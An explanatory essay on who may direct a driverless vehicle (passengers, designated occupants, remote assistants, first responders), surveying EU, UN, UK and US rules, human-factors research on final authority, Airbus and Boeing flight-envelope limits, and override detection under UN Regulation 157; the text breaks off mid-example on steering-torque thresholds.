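# Who a driverless vehicle obeys: occupant override, remote commands, emergency vehicles and unclear instructions

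## Who can direct a driverless vehicle, and what they can ask of it

A driverless vehicle can drive itself on the road, under set conditions, with nobody at the controls. Robotaxis are the best-known kind. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles across more than two dozen major cities, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. People still direct these vehicles. Engineers write rules into the software before the trip, a passenger picks the destination, company staff help from an office when the vehicle gets stuck, and a police officer may wave it to the kerb.

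Those instructions can conflict. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped behind a delivery van on a narrow street. The passenger, late for a train, says "keep going". A remote assistant watching the camera feed sends "wait". Then a siren sounds behind the robotaxi. Each instruction is reasonable on its own, but the vehicle cannot follow them all. We have to work out what each party was asking the vehicle to do before we can decide whether a designated person on board should outrank the others.

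### The driving task and the choices outside it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive the vehicle. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a system counts as an ADS only if it can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task consists of steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, and planning and signalling manoeuvres, all in real time.

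The driving task has two layers, which the European Commission separated by timescale in 2022. Operational functions ran over milliseconds, like braking for a sudden hazard, and tactical functions ran over seconds, like choosing a lane or overtaking. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) defines the layers by abilities instead. An operational function now means controlling the vehicle's motion from moment to moment through tiny changes in steering, braking and acceleration. A tactical function means perceiving the surroundings and planning and carrying out manoeuvres, including deciding whether to overtake, when to start and how fast to go.

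The strategic choices above both are when to travel, where to go and which points to pass through. The EU definition excludes these from the driving task, so a passenger who changes the destination halfway is not doing any of the driving. The passenger's "keep going" is hard to interpret because it could mean "don't end my trip", which is strategic, or "pull out round the van", which is tactical.

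An ADS works only inside its operational design domain, the set of conditions it was designed for, such as an area, a type of road, a time of day or a range of weather. When it reaches the edge of that domain, or when something breaks, it may have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping the vehicle as safely as it can. The stable, stopped state that results is called the minimal risk condition. An amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with the term UN drafters prefer, "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The definition is still unsettled, and in October 2026 British officials listed open questions about it in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Stopping does not resolve every conflict, because a robotaxi stopped safely in a narrow street can still block an ambulance behind it.

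### Who gives the instructions

Laws and standards use dozens of names for the people involved with a driverless vehicle. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary on the site NewlyPossible.org, compares the names used in UN, European, American and Asian rules and in SAE J3016, the technical standard that much of the vocabulary comes from. The table below groups these roles by the level of control each normally reaches.

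| Source of the instruction | Some names in laws and standards | Level it normally reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Driver on board | In-vehicle driver (SAE J3016); *Fahrzeugführer* (Germany); human driver (Texas) | All three levels, once this person is driving |
| Designated occupant | On-board operator (EU, Croatia); in-vehicle ADS assistant (SAE J3016); fallback user (UN); user-in-charge (UK) | Depends on the role: route, stops and a few manoeuvres for an on-board operator; operational control only for someone who takes over as driver |
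| Ordinary passenger | Passenger (SAE J3016, UN, China) | Strategic: destination and stops |
| Owner or fleet operator | Owner (Texas); *Halter* (Germany); transport service operator (EU) | Strategic: whether, when and where the vehicle runs |
| Remote assistant | Remote assistant (SAE J3016, California); remote intervention operator (EU) | Tactical, through advice, approval or a new goal; in the EU also route and stops |
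| Remote driver | Remote driver (SAE J3016, California); *fernlenkende Person* (Germany) | Tactical and operational |
| First responder | Authorised official directing traffic (1968 road-traffic convention); road-safety agent (UN) | Tactical, from outside the vehicle; sometimes strategic, as with an order to avoid a road |
| Manufacturer's programming | Part of the ADS | Tactical and operational throughout the trip, plus limits on which strategic choices are available |

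Here, a "designated occupant" is a person in the vehicle whom the law, the owner or the operator has authorized to command it. The label is descriptive, and no major legal text uses it as a standard term. The closest legal terms cover two quite different jobs.

One is the EU's on-board operator, who never drives. The operator may switch the ADS on or off, request a minimal risk manoeuvre, and change the route or stopping points. When the vehicle is at a standstill, the operator may also confirm a manoeuvre proposed by the ADS. After an emergency stop, the operator may ask the ADS to drive at up to 6 km/h to a better spot nearby. The role exists only "where applicable to the ADS safety concept", so a manufacturer can design a vehicle without one.

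The other job belongs to someone who is expected to drive if necessary. The UN's fallback user must sit in the right place, be able to take over, and be in contact with the steering control before the ADS finishes handing over. Britain's user-in-charge must be qualified and ready to respond when the vehicle signals that a human should take over. The case for giving "the person on board" the last word is very different depending on which of these jobs that person has, and most robotaxi riders have neither. In the UN scheme, a passenger is a user who is neither a driver nor a fallback user.

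Some jurisdictions let the same role be performed from inside the vehicle or remotely, so a person's location alone does not determine whether they can direct it. Japan's chief supervisor for driverless services may ride in the vehicle or watch from afar. German law defines its "technical supervision" by function, so that person may also be on board or remote. Ontario's pilot for automated trucks uses the term "remote assistant" even for someone who may be inside the truck. EU law comes closest to creating the conflict in the narrow street, because its remote intervention operator may do from outside whatever the on-board operator may do from inside, "provided it is safe to do so". The definitions of these two roles contain no rule for disagreements between the operators.

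### Commands, requests and information

A command is an input that the vehicle has to carry out. For example, when a remote driver in an office turns a steering wheel, the vehicle's road wheels turn. A request specifies an outcome and leaves the ADS to decide how, when and sometimes whether to produce it. Information is a fact or judgement, such as "that light is red", that the ADS uses in making its own decision about what to do.

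Most of the on-board powers the EU lists are powers to make requests. The operator may "request" a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the ADS then finds a place to stop and stops the vehicle. A passenger who says "keep going" is also making a request, even if it sounds like an order. A siren provides information, though traffic law also attaches a duty to it. A remote assistant's "wait" is harder to classify because its effect may depend on the vehicle. It might hold the brakes on until the assistant releases them, or it might be one more input to the planning software.

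Regulators have had trouble with the same boundary. In a privately owned car, the person in the driver's seat may press a button to end automated driving, and it has been unclear whether that is a command. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a clarification of the UN text, because readers could take the original wording to mean that the ADS must begin handing over whenever the user asks. In their version, as GlobalAutoRegs summarised it, the handover for the systems concerned would start only if the ADS can assess the user as available to drive, so pressing the button would be a conditional request.

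Companies have an interest in describing what a remote assistant provides as "information". The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, wrote in a 2023 best-practice document that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as the driving task. In this view, the assistant supplies facts and the ADS drives. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, rejects this view in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*. He reasons that an ADS confident enough to act would not need remote assistance, so the assistant's answer must be able to change what the vehicle does, and the person giving it has a duty to take care. Answering some of the usual questions, such as whether a light is red or green, is also part of the driving task as ordinarily understood.

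A decent reply to Koopman is that the assistant does not control the vehicle in the way a driver does, because the ADS may check the assistant's answer against its own sensors and can still brake if a child steps out. That seems right, but the distinction between information and a command only establishes who is steering and leaves open who should answer for the result. If a robotaxi would have stayed behind the van but moves off because someone in a control room told it the road was clear, that person helped to cause whatever happens next.

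### Authority, ability and responsibility

Authority is permission to command the vehicle, ability is having the means to make it comply, and responsibility is answering for what happens. In an ordinary car the driver has all three, which is probably why people rarely distinguish them. With a driverless vehicle, someone can easily have one without the others.

Under the 1968 UN road-traffic convention, road users must follow the instructions of a police officer directing traffic, which take precedence over signs, signals and the ordinary rules of the road. But an officer with this authority still can't direct a driverless vehicle by raising a hand if the ADS fails to recognise the gesture. Conversely, a passenger without authority may find a way to operate controls that were never meant for passengers. In EU approval paperwork, manufacturers must therefore describe their protection against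 simple unauthorised activation and intervention.

Someone who gave a driverless vehicle no instruction can still be responsible for how it drives. Florida and Texas treat the engaged ADS as the vehicle's operator when applying traffic law, but Texas generally sends the citation to the owner or to the company that holds the commercial authorisation. In California, the operator is whoever sits in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the technology to engage. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for how the vehicle behaves while its automated feature is driving, and generally protects the user-in-charge from liability for offences arising from that driving.

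Koopman distinguishes two jobs that a designated occupant, such as an attendant on a driverless shuttle, could have. A supervisor watches continuously and must step in even when the vehicle has not signalled a problem, while a decider only responds when the vehicle requests a decision. It is unfair to blame someone hired as a decider for failing to notice a hazard, and being able to override the ADS does not by itself make a decider a supervisor. Koopman also insists that injured people should not have to work out which person or company was at fault before they receive compensation.

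### The main legal instruments

No single law governs who can direct a driverless vehicle and what they can ask of it. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic assumed a human driver. Its later Article 34 *bis* treats the requirement for a driver as met while the vehicle is using an automated driving system (ADS) that complies with the rules, but it doesn't declare the ADS to be a driver.

In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles that run in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or in a car park. The wider EU scheme has allowed such vehicles only in small series, at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The March 2026 amendment prepares for lifting that cap, starting with automated valet parking. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a technical supervisor can approve alternative manoeuvres or switch off the automated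 function, but does not drive the vehicle. Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but has not yet brought the full authorisation regime into force.

The United States leaves most of this regulation to the states. California's 2026 rules, for example, distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants and set duties towards first responders. No federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed chapters on emergency responders and remote assistance. The comment period runs to 31 July 2027.

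### Where the UN rules stand

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, has produced the closest thing to worldwide rules for driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026 it adopted matching requirements for automated driving systems (ADS), voting separately under two treaties with different legal effects. Accounts conflict on when the rules take effect.

The 1958 Agreement covers countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and members recognise one another's approvals. Its text is UN Regulation No. 185, which applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. The Korea Herald, carrying a report from the news agency AFP, said that more than half of the agreement's 62 parties took part in the June vote and agreed unanimously. That vote did not bring the regulation into force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026),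 as keeper of the treaty, sent the parties a formal notice that still calls the text "Draft United Nations Regulation No. [185]". The parties have six months from the notice to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day.

Six months from 30 July 2026 ends on 30 January 2027. Of the 62 parties, 13 would have to object to block No. 185, which looks unlikely after a unanimous vote. As of early December 2026, it is a draft that the Forum has passed but that is not yet binding. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected wait as "roughly one month". The treaty notice is later and is the formal legal act, so it should prevail. It also fits the January 2027 date that the secretary of the responsible UN working party gave AFP, reported in The Straits Times' *First global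 rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

The 1998 Agreement includes the United States, China and Canada, which are outside the 1958 treaty. Its text is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explained before the vote that the Forum's endorsement is enough to establish a regulation of this kind. There is no six-month wait like the one for No. 185. Once established, the regulation serves as a template for national law. Under the agreement, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and a country that finds it cannot do so gives the Forum written notice of the reason. No. 26 therefore creates no duty for an American robotaxi company until American regulators act on it.

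Drafters are already working on changes. Working papers from a meeting in Sydney in October 2026 use both numbers as if settled. A second phase, proposed in a request listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would involve at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. Neither the working papers nor the request changes the legal position of either text.

According to a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN text refers to some kind of remote support 19 times but defines only "remote termination", which means disabling automated features from a distance. The text also requires vehicles to respond to "road-safety agents" but doesn't define who they are. Draft guidance, in an extract on GlobalAutoRegs, gives examples of what an agent might want a vehicle to do, such as pull over, get out of the way or not overtake. It allows manufacturers to meet this need through remote intervention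 or by letting the agent drive. Britain has proposed dividing remote support into termination, fleet management, assistance and driving, and has asked what an automated driving system (ADS) should do if expected remote help doesn't arrive.

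## Should the person on board have the last word?

The EU's definitions leave open who wins when two people directing a vehicle disagree. Engineers who study how people work with machines have a long-standing default answer, which is that the human must have final authority over the automation. They developed it largely for aircraft, where "the human" is a trained pilot sitting at the controls. Applied to a driverless vehicle, the argument runs roughly as follows:

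1. The person on board bears the risk, since that person gets hurt if the vehicle crashes.
2. That person may know something the vehicle doesn't.
3. Others can hold that person responsible for the outcome.
4. So when the person's command conflicts with the vehicle's plan, or with a command from someone elsewhere, the person's command should prevail.

All three premises are true of an airline captain. For a robotaxi passenger, the first is true, the second is sometimes true, and the third is mostly false. The conclusion also requires that the person will usually choose better than whatever they are overruling, a premise people tend to leave out. Those who argue against final authority mostly dispute this premise.

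### Degrees of authority

"Final authority" can mean anything from making every decision to having a few seconds to object. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying how people should control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and they set out a ten-step scale of who decides what. At level 1 the person makes the whole decision and the computer only carries it out. The computer lists options at level 2, recommends one at level 3, and at level 4 selects an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all. (These are not the SAE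 levels 0 to 5 that carmakers quote, which classify how much of the driving a system performs.)

A person keeps the last word up to level 6 and loses it at level 7. But a robotaxi operates at several levels at once. The passenger picks the destination, which is close to level 1. If a remote assistant has to approve a path round a parked van, that manoeuvre is at level 5 for the assistant and level 7 or higher for the passenger, who can only watch. No single person has final authority over the whole vehicle, so we have to ask who has it for each decision.

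The scale also doesn't measure whether the person can decide well, so a vehicle that gives its passenger a veto button counts as level 6 even if the passenger is asleep.

### Why pilots get the last word

The classic case for human authority comes from Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames centre. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) starts from American aviation rules, which make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and give that pilot nearly unlimited authority in return. Billings took this as an axiom and worked out what it requires. To command, a pilot must be involved in the flight, which means having information about it and being able to monitor the automation and predict what it will do. The automation should also monitor the pilot, because people fail too, and each must have information about the other's intent.

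On this view, an override button is the least important part of having authority, because someone who has not followed the flight cannot use it well. Billings thought several accidents and near-accidents happened partly because crews were not following closely enough what the automation was doing, including one in which a China Airlines 747 went out of control near San Francisco.

Billings wanted to keep people in charge because of the second premise, about knowledge. People are good at picking a signal out of noise, reasoning under uncertainty, and forming concepts that fit a new situation. Aircraft also fail in ways no designer foresaw. One of Billings's examples was the DC-10 that lost an engine, and with it all its hydraulic controls, near Sioux City in 1989. The crew steered it to the airport by varying the thrust of the remaining engines.

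Billings believed that computers could handle new situations only in narrow, well-understood domains, but a claim about the computers of 1991 is weak evidence about vehicles in 2026. An ADS with sensors on every side also covers far more of the road than a passenger in the back seat can see. The passenger's advantage is knowing about things like their own chest pain, a burning smell in the cabin, the child they have just left on the pavement, or the man outside who has been following them. Nearly all of this bears on whether to stop, where to go and whether to open the doors, and very little on how to steer. There are exceptions, such as a passenger who lives on the street and knows that the puddle ahead is a metre deep, but even then they only need to tell the vehicle to avoid it, and the vehicle can determine how.

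The first premise, about risk, is less helpful to the passenger than it looks. An airliner may carry 150 people whose lives are at stake, and nobody proposes that the passenger in row 14 should be able to overrule the captain. Pedestrians and cyclists bear some of a robotaxi's risk as well, and they get no vote. Bearing a risk seems to give someone a good claim to refuse more of it, by stopping and getting out. It gives them a much weaker claim to impose risk on other people, by ordering the vehicle to pull out when the ADS has judged that it shouldn't. (The airliner comparison isn't perfect, because an airliner has a captain on board and a robotaxi may have nobody.)

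The remaining argument concerns responsibility. The law gives pilots both authority and responsibility, but it mostly gives robotaxi passengers neither, since the laws described earlier hold companies, owners or the ADS responsible for driving. Legislators could change those laws, but the argument would then be circular, because we would be making passengers responsible to justify giving them authority, when that authority is what makes it fair to hold them responsible.

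Billings's memorandum defines "human-centered automation" to exclude fully autonomous systems, because humans have no critical role in such a system after engineers have designed it. Anyone who wants to use Billings's principles to argue that passengers should have the last word would first have to make the passenger an operator, with a real task, training and a flow of information.

Information is the easiest of these to provide. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), an interview study, many riders wanted the vehicle to explain what it was doing, and one said an explanation would give "a sense of control". Riders also wanted someone to teach them about the emergency controls, perhaps while they waited for pickup. A company could meet all of these sensible requests, and make riders feel more in control, without letting anyone on board overrule anything.

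### How a person can make things worse

A person with final authority may be too slow to use it. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) split awareness of a situation into perceiving the important facts, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next. A person can fail at any of the three, and one who gets them all right may still have no time to act. When there is no time, they argued, it may be unwise to blame someone for the accident just because that person was given all the authority. Drivers need time to take back control even with a wheel in front of them, and a passenger would have to look up from a phone first.

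Inattention is partly a product of the job. Automation has created posts in which people have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", as the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) put it. In the standard driving example, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat behind the wheel with full authority to brake. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, place the operator's complacency at the core of the accident investigation. If a person whose only task is to watch the road stops watching it, we shouldn't expect more attention from a passenger who has paid to avoid that task.

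Passengers may also be unqualified or malicious. A robotaxi passenger needs no driving licence, and may be a child or drunk. Pilots go through years of selection before they can fly an aircraft, but anyone with the app can ride in a robotaxi. A passenger with binding tactical authority could order the vehicle through a red light to escape the police, or into a crowd.

None of this shows that the machine will do better. Billings described automatic systems that sensed a failing engine on a propeller aircraft and turned its propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag. Several accidents followed when such systems shut down engines that were working properly. In other accidents, the system correctly dealt with the bad engine and the pilots then shut down the good one. Whoever has the last word will sometimes use it wrongly, so we need a way to compare the two kinds of mistake.

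### When a machine may take authority from a driver

Inagaki and Sheridan built a small probability model for this comparison and concluded that a machine may need to take authority from a driver without asking, even in a system designed around human control.

In their first case, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. A computer monitors both the traffic and the driver, and it can misjudge either. It can respond with a warning, or it can brake by itself. Assuming that its two kinds of error are independent, the chance of preventing the crash is:

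- with a warning: P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer recognises that the driver isn't acting) × P(driver responds to the warning)
- with automatic braking: P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer recognises that the driver isn't acting)

The two lines differ only in the last factor of the first, which can't be more than 1, so automatic braking prevents at least as many crashes as a warning does. The paper leaves the probabilities as symbols, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. If the computer recognises the danger 95% of the time and the driver's inaction 98% of the time, braking prevents 93% of these crashes. If drivers respond properly to 70% of warnings, a warning prevents 65%.

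The second case is closer to an override dispute. A driver is about to change lanes and has not noticed a faster vehicle coming up from behind. The computer can warn the driver, apply "soft protection", which stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver override it by pushing harder, or apply "hard protection", which ignores the driver's steering for a while. The formulas have the same form as in the first case. A warning or soft protection works only if the driver gives up the manoeuvre, so hard protection prevents the most crashes.

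But the computer will sometimes detect danger where there is none. All three designs make this mistake equally often, but the consequences differ. A false warning is annoying. If soft protection activates by mistake, the driver can override it, whereas hard protection blocks a safe lane change.

The model leaves out how often each situation arises, and this matters a lot. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 lane changes are dangerous, and the computer catches 95% of those while raising a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones. Hard protection would stop nine or ten dangerous lane changes and block about a hundred safe ones. That is probably worthwhile if a blocked lane change delays the car by a few seconds, but not if the driver was swerving to avoid something the computer had missed.

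In simulator experiments reported without figures, Inagaki and two colleagues compared warnings with machine action, using a computer that never made a mistake. Warnings did not prevent enough accidents when drivers ignored them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but dislike it stopping them from doing what they want. Their compromise is soft protection, which lets the person take back control.

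All of this concerns a licensed driver who is already driving. In a robotaxi, the ADS drives and the passenger might interrupt. The same arithmetic applies if we treat the passenger as the imperfect monitor. A stop request that the ADS may decline is like a warning, while a stop command that it must obey is like automatic braking. When the passenger has spotted a real danger, the command will prevent at least as many crashes as the request.

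The difficulty is that those cases are likely to be rare. Suppose the ADS misses a serious danger on one trip in 100,000, passengers notice half of these in time, and on one trip in 1,000 a passenger panics over nothing. Passengers would then make about 200 mistaken stops for each useful one. These numbers are invented too, and whether passengers should be able to stop the vehicle depends heavily on how much harm a mistaken stop does. Stopping beside an empty kerb at 20 km/h does almost none, but stopping in the middle lane of a motorway could kill someone. The calculation shows what a designer needs to measure, and it suggests that a passenger's authority to stop the vehicle should vary with where the vehicle is.

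### Airbus, Boeing and the limits of a pilot's authority

Aircraft makers have disagreed about a similar question for almost forty years. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can therefore block an input that would take the aircraft outside its safe range, or "flight envelope".

Airbus chose hard limits for its A320, which entered service in 1988. In normal operation the pilot cannot exceed set values of bank, pitch or angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air; too large an angle causes a stall). Billings noted that a pilot could get past these limits only by switching off parts of the flight-control computers or by flying below the values at which the protections cut out. Boeing traditionally prefers soft limits. On the 777, the controls resist as the aircraft nears a limit,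 but the pilot can exceed it by continuing to push. McDonnell Douglas had also let MD-11 pilots override the limits with extra force.

| | Airbus hard limits | Boeing soft limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot pushes past a set limit | Computers refuse in normal operation | Controls resist, then yield to more force |
| Main benefit | A panicking pilot cannot stall or overstress the aircraft while the protection works | The pilot can use the whole aircraft in an emergency |
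| Main danger | The computers may be wrong, or the limit may be wrong for the emergency | The pilot may be wrong |

Billings favoured soft limits, because hard ones put the designer in ultimate command. Billings offered some suggestive evidence. One crew had banked a modern wide-body airliner to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. Other crews had exceeded the legal limits on acceleration, and nearly all of those aircraft survived, though with damage. The first example is weak, since the A320's hard limits allow up to 67 degrees of bank. The second is better, but it doesn't show how many of those aircraft would have got into trouble at all if hard limits had been protecting them. Billings admitted that such emergencies are so rare that empirical support for either philosophy is hard to find.

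The famous accidents don't settle the question either. In 1988 an Airbus A320 making a low, slow pass at an air show at Habsheim in France flew into trees. The crew had flown so low and slowly that some of the protection no longer applied, and no limit on the controls could have restored the height they needed, though people sometimes blame the computers for overruling the pilot. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection, and a pilot held the nose up until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. That accident is a good reason not to rely on a protection that disappears when the crew is most confused, but it gives little reason to reject hard limits while they are working.

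Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software reading a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but on the MAX it did not stop this software. The pilots could still cut power to the trim motor with switches, so they formally had the last word, but Boeing had not described the software in the manuals before the first crash. The accidents are poor evidence against letting pilots overpower automation through the controls, because pulling back did not work as pilots expected. They do support Billings's point that authority is of little use to people who don't know what they are trying to override.

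Airbus and Boeing disagree only about how to handle a narrow range near the limits of safe flight. Short of those limits, both let a trained crew fly the aircraft, so neither design is a good precedent for passengers. The idea of a soft limit might carry over, though. A robotaxi could decline a first request to stop on a bridge, explain why, and comply if the passenger insists. But a pilot who applies extra force probably understands the controls and is making a deliberate choice, while a passenger who presses the button again, harder, may just be frightened.

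### Matching authority to ability

Flemisch and colleagues examine how control relates to ability, authority and responsibility. They often compare the person and the vehicle to a rider and a horse. The horse is an intelligent agent that judges for itself where to put its feet, and horse and rider use the reins to negotiate direction, speed and complex manoeuvres. Control can pass between them or be shared, and it can work at different levels at once. On this view, it is slightly odd to ask which of them has the last word about everything.

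The consistency rule in this line of research is easy to state:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

No one should be given more control than they are able to exercise, or be held responsible for more than they were allowed to control. Ability depends on time, tools and information as well as skill, so it can change from one second to the next. A driver who can normally brake well loses that ability when a hazard appears half a second away. Under this rule, authority should then move to the machine and responsibility to the people behind it.

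In HAVEit, an EU research project on highly automated cars, the automation could take over in an emergency when the driver could not react in time, but the driver could still take back control. The designers knew this was inconsistent, but they did it because the law at the time required that a driver could always override the system.

The rule is a design principle, not an experimental result, but it gives clear answers for a robotaxi. A passenger with no wheel, pedals or licence cannot steer, so should have no authority over steering and no responsibility for it. The same passenger can judge that they feel ill or want to go home, so under the rule they can have authority to end or redirect the trip. A trained shuttle attendant can also look down the road before confirming a manoeuvre, and could reasonably have authority to refuse it.

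The rule that a person's authority should match their ability is incomplete, because designers decide how much ability the person has. A company can remove the steering wheel, observe that the passenger can't steer, and conclude that the passenger should have no authority to steer. That reasoning follows the rule, but the rule doesn't settle whether the company should have removed the wheel. That depends on whether passengers with wheels would cause more crashes than they prevent, which seems very likely for untrained, unlicensed and inattentive people.

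### Meaningful human control without controls

Is a vehicle still under human control if its passenger can't drive? Philosophers and lawyers first faced the question of human control with autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force without defining it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control and began to apply them to automated driving.

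The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts about the world. This response must be robust, meaning that the system's behaviour would change to match if those reasons or facts were different. The paper illustrates this with a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but did so by relying on snow in the background. A robotaxi that pulled over for every loud, high-pitched noise would have the same defect, even if it responded well to real sirens.

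The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to be on board. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that being present is not enough for control, since someone may be able to press a button but lack the information, options or capacity to use it well. A system can also be under meaningful human control without always following its operator's reasons, if it sufficiently follows those of other relevant people, such as designers or legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated vehicle should comply with all public traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not with an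 individual driver's interpretation of them.

Suppose a robotaxi has no passenger controls, not even a stop button or a microphone. If a passenger is late and wants to go faster, the vehicle's failure to respond is no problem for tracking, because there is good reason to ignore the request. But if the passenger is having a heart attack, the vehicle drives on just the same, so it fails to track a reason that almost anyone would count as relevant. A stop button, a voice channel or a link to a human operator would each help that reason reach the vehicle or somebody who can direct it, without giving the passenger command of the driving.

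The passenger also fails the tracing condition. Someone who got in five minutes ago doesn't really understand what the ADS can do and has no reason to feel responsible for its driving. Someone else has to meet the condition, and there may be no one who does. In the military version of the problem, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for using it properly, while commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen with robotaxis. Engineers could know that the software struggles with hand signals but think of street operations as another department's job, while the operations manager accepts responsibility for the fleet but believes that it handles hand signals well. No single person would then both understand the system and accept responsibility for it, as tracing requires. Giving the passenger an emergency button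 would not solve this problem, and might make it harder to see by supplying somebody to blame.

This account is arguably too easy on companies. A firm could satisfy both conditions while giving its passengers very little say, since the conditions do not settle whose reasons count or whose should win when they conflict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that settling this takes a further moral argument. Meaningful human control is also hard to measure. According to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), researchers lacked methods for directly evaluating whether the interaction between a driver and an automated car supports such control. The study combines what people do with what they report feeling in a simulator, where they overtake on a two-lane road while the car controls its speed and shares the steering. Its participants are drivers, so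 even a good measure of their control would need adapting for passengers in the back seat.

A trained attendant could pass the tracing test where a passenger fails it, but only if the attendant knows what the vehicle does badly, has enough time and information to act on that knowledge, and has accepted the job knowing that others will hold them to account. An attendant with only an afternoon's training and an emergency stop button does no better on the test than a passenger.

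## Taking over by steering wheel, pedal or switch

Many cars that can drive themselves still have a steering wheel, pedals and a licensed person in the driver's seat who, unlike a robotaxi passenger, can take over. The car has to detect whether a push on the wheel is deliberate, because the driver may have seen a hazard or may just be reaching for a coffee.

### How a car detects an override

Ordinary cars already have most of the hardware. A sensor in the steering column measures torque, the twisting force on the wheel, in newton-metres (N·m). Another measures the wheel's angle, which the car can compare with the angle the ADS has commanded. The pedals have sensors too. A switch turns automated driving on and off. Sensors in the driver's seat and belt show whether anyone is sitting there, and a camera tracks that person's eyes and head.

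*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how a car must respond to these signals. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The override clauses of the 2023 text appear to be current, since the supplement described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) concerned restarting and lane changes.

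In this regulation, an override is a driver's input that takes priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system is still active. Deactivation switches the system off. The system can issue a transition demand, a warning that the driver must resume driving.

| What the driver does | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Turns the wheel hard enough for long enough | Yields the steering, and switches off if the driver is holding the wheel |
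| Brakes harder than the system is braking | Yields control of speed and issues a transition demand; switches off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Presses the accelerator | May yield control of speed; issues a transition demand if the press is firm enough; switches off if it has yielded and the driver is holding the wheel |
| Uses the off switch, for example with a double press | Switches off, provided the driver has control of the steering |
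| Operates the indicator | Issues a transition demand |
| Unbuckles, or leaves the seat for more than a second | Issues a transition demand |

The system must also keep checking that the driver is available, meaning present and able to take over. It must have detected at least two separate signs of this, such as blinking and a conscious head movement, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning and issues a transition demand within 15 seconds.

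Attentiveness is a stricter test than availability. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task. Someone reading email on the car's screen can be available without being attentive. The regulation allows this while the system drives, but attentiveness matters once the driver touches the wheel.

### Choosing the threshold

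The steering threshold must include a force and a duration, and it must vary with the driver's attentiveness. The regulation gives no figures, so each manufacturer has to justify its own figures to the testers. In 2016 OICA, the carmakers' trade association, proposed objective override thresholds for an earlier steering rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016).

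An example with invented numbers shows why the choice is awkward. Suppose the torque from accidental touches follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 N·m, while the torque from deliberate pushes has a mean of 5 N·m and a standard deviation of 1.5 N·m. For simplicity, we count only pushes in one direction.

- **Threshold of 3 N·m:** an accidental touch has to be three standard deviations above its mean to count, which happens about 0.1% of the time. A deliberate push falls short about 9% of the time.
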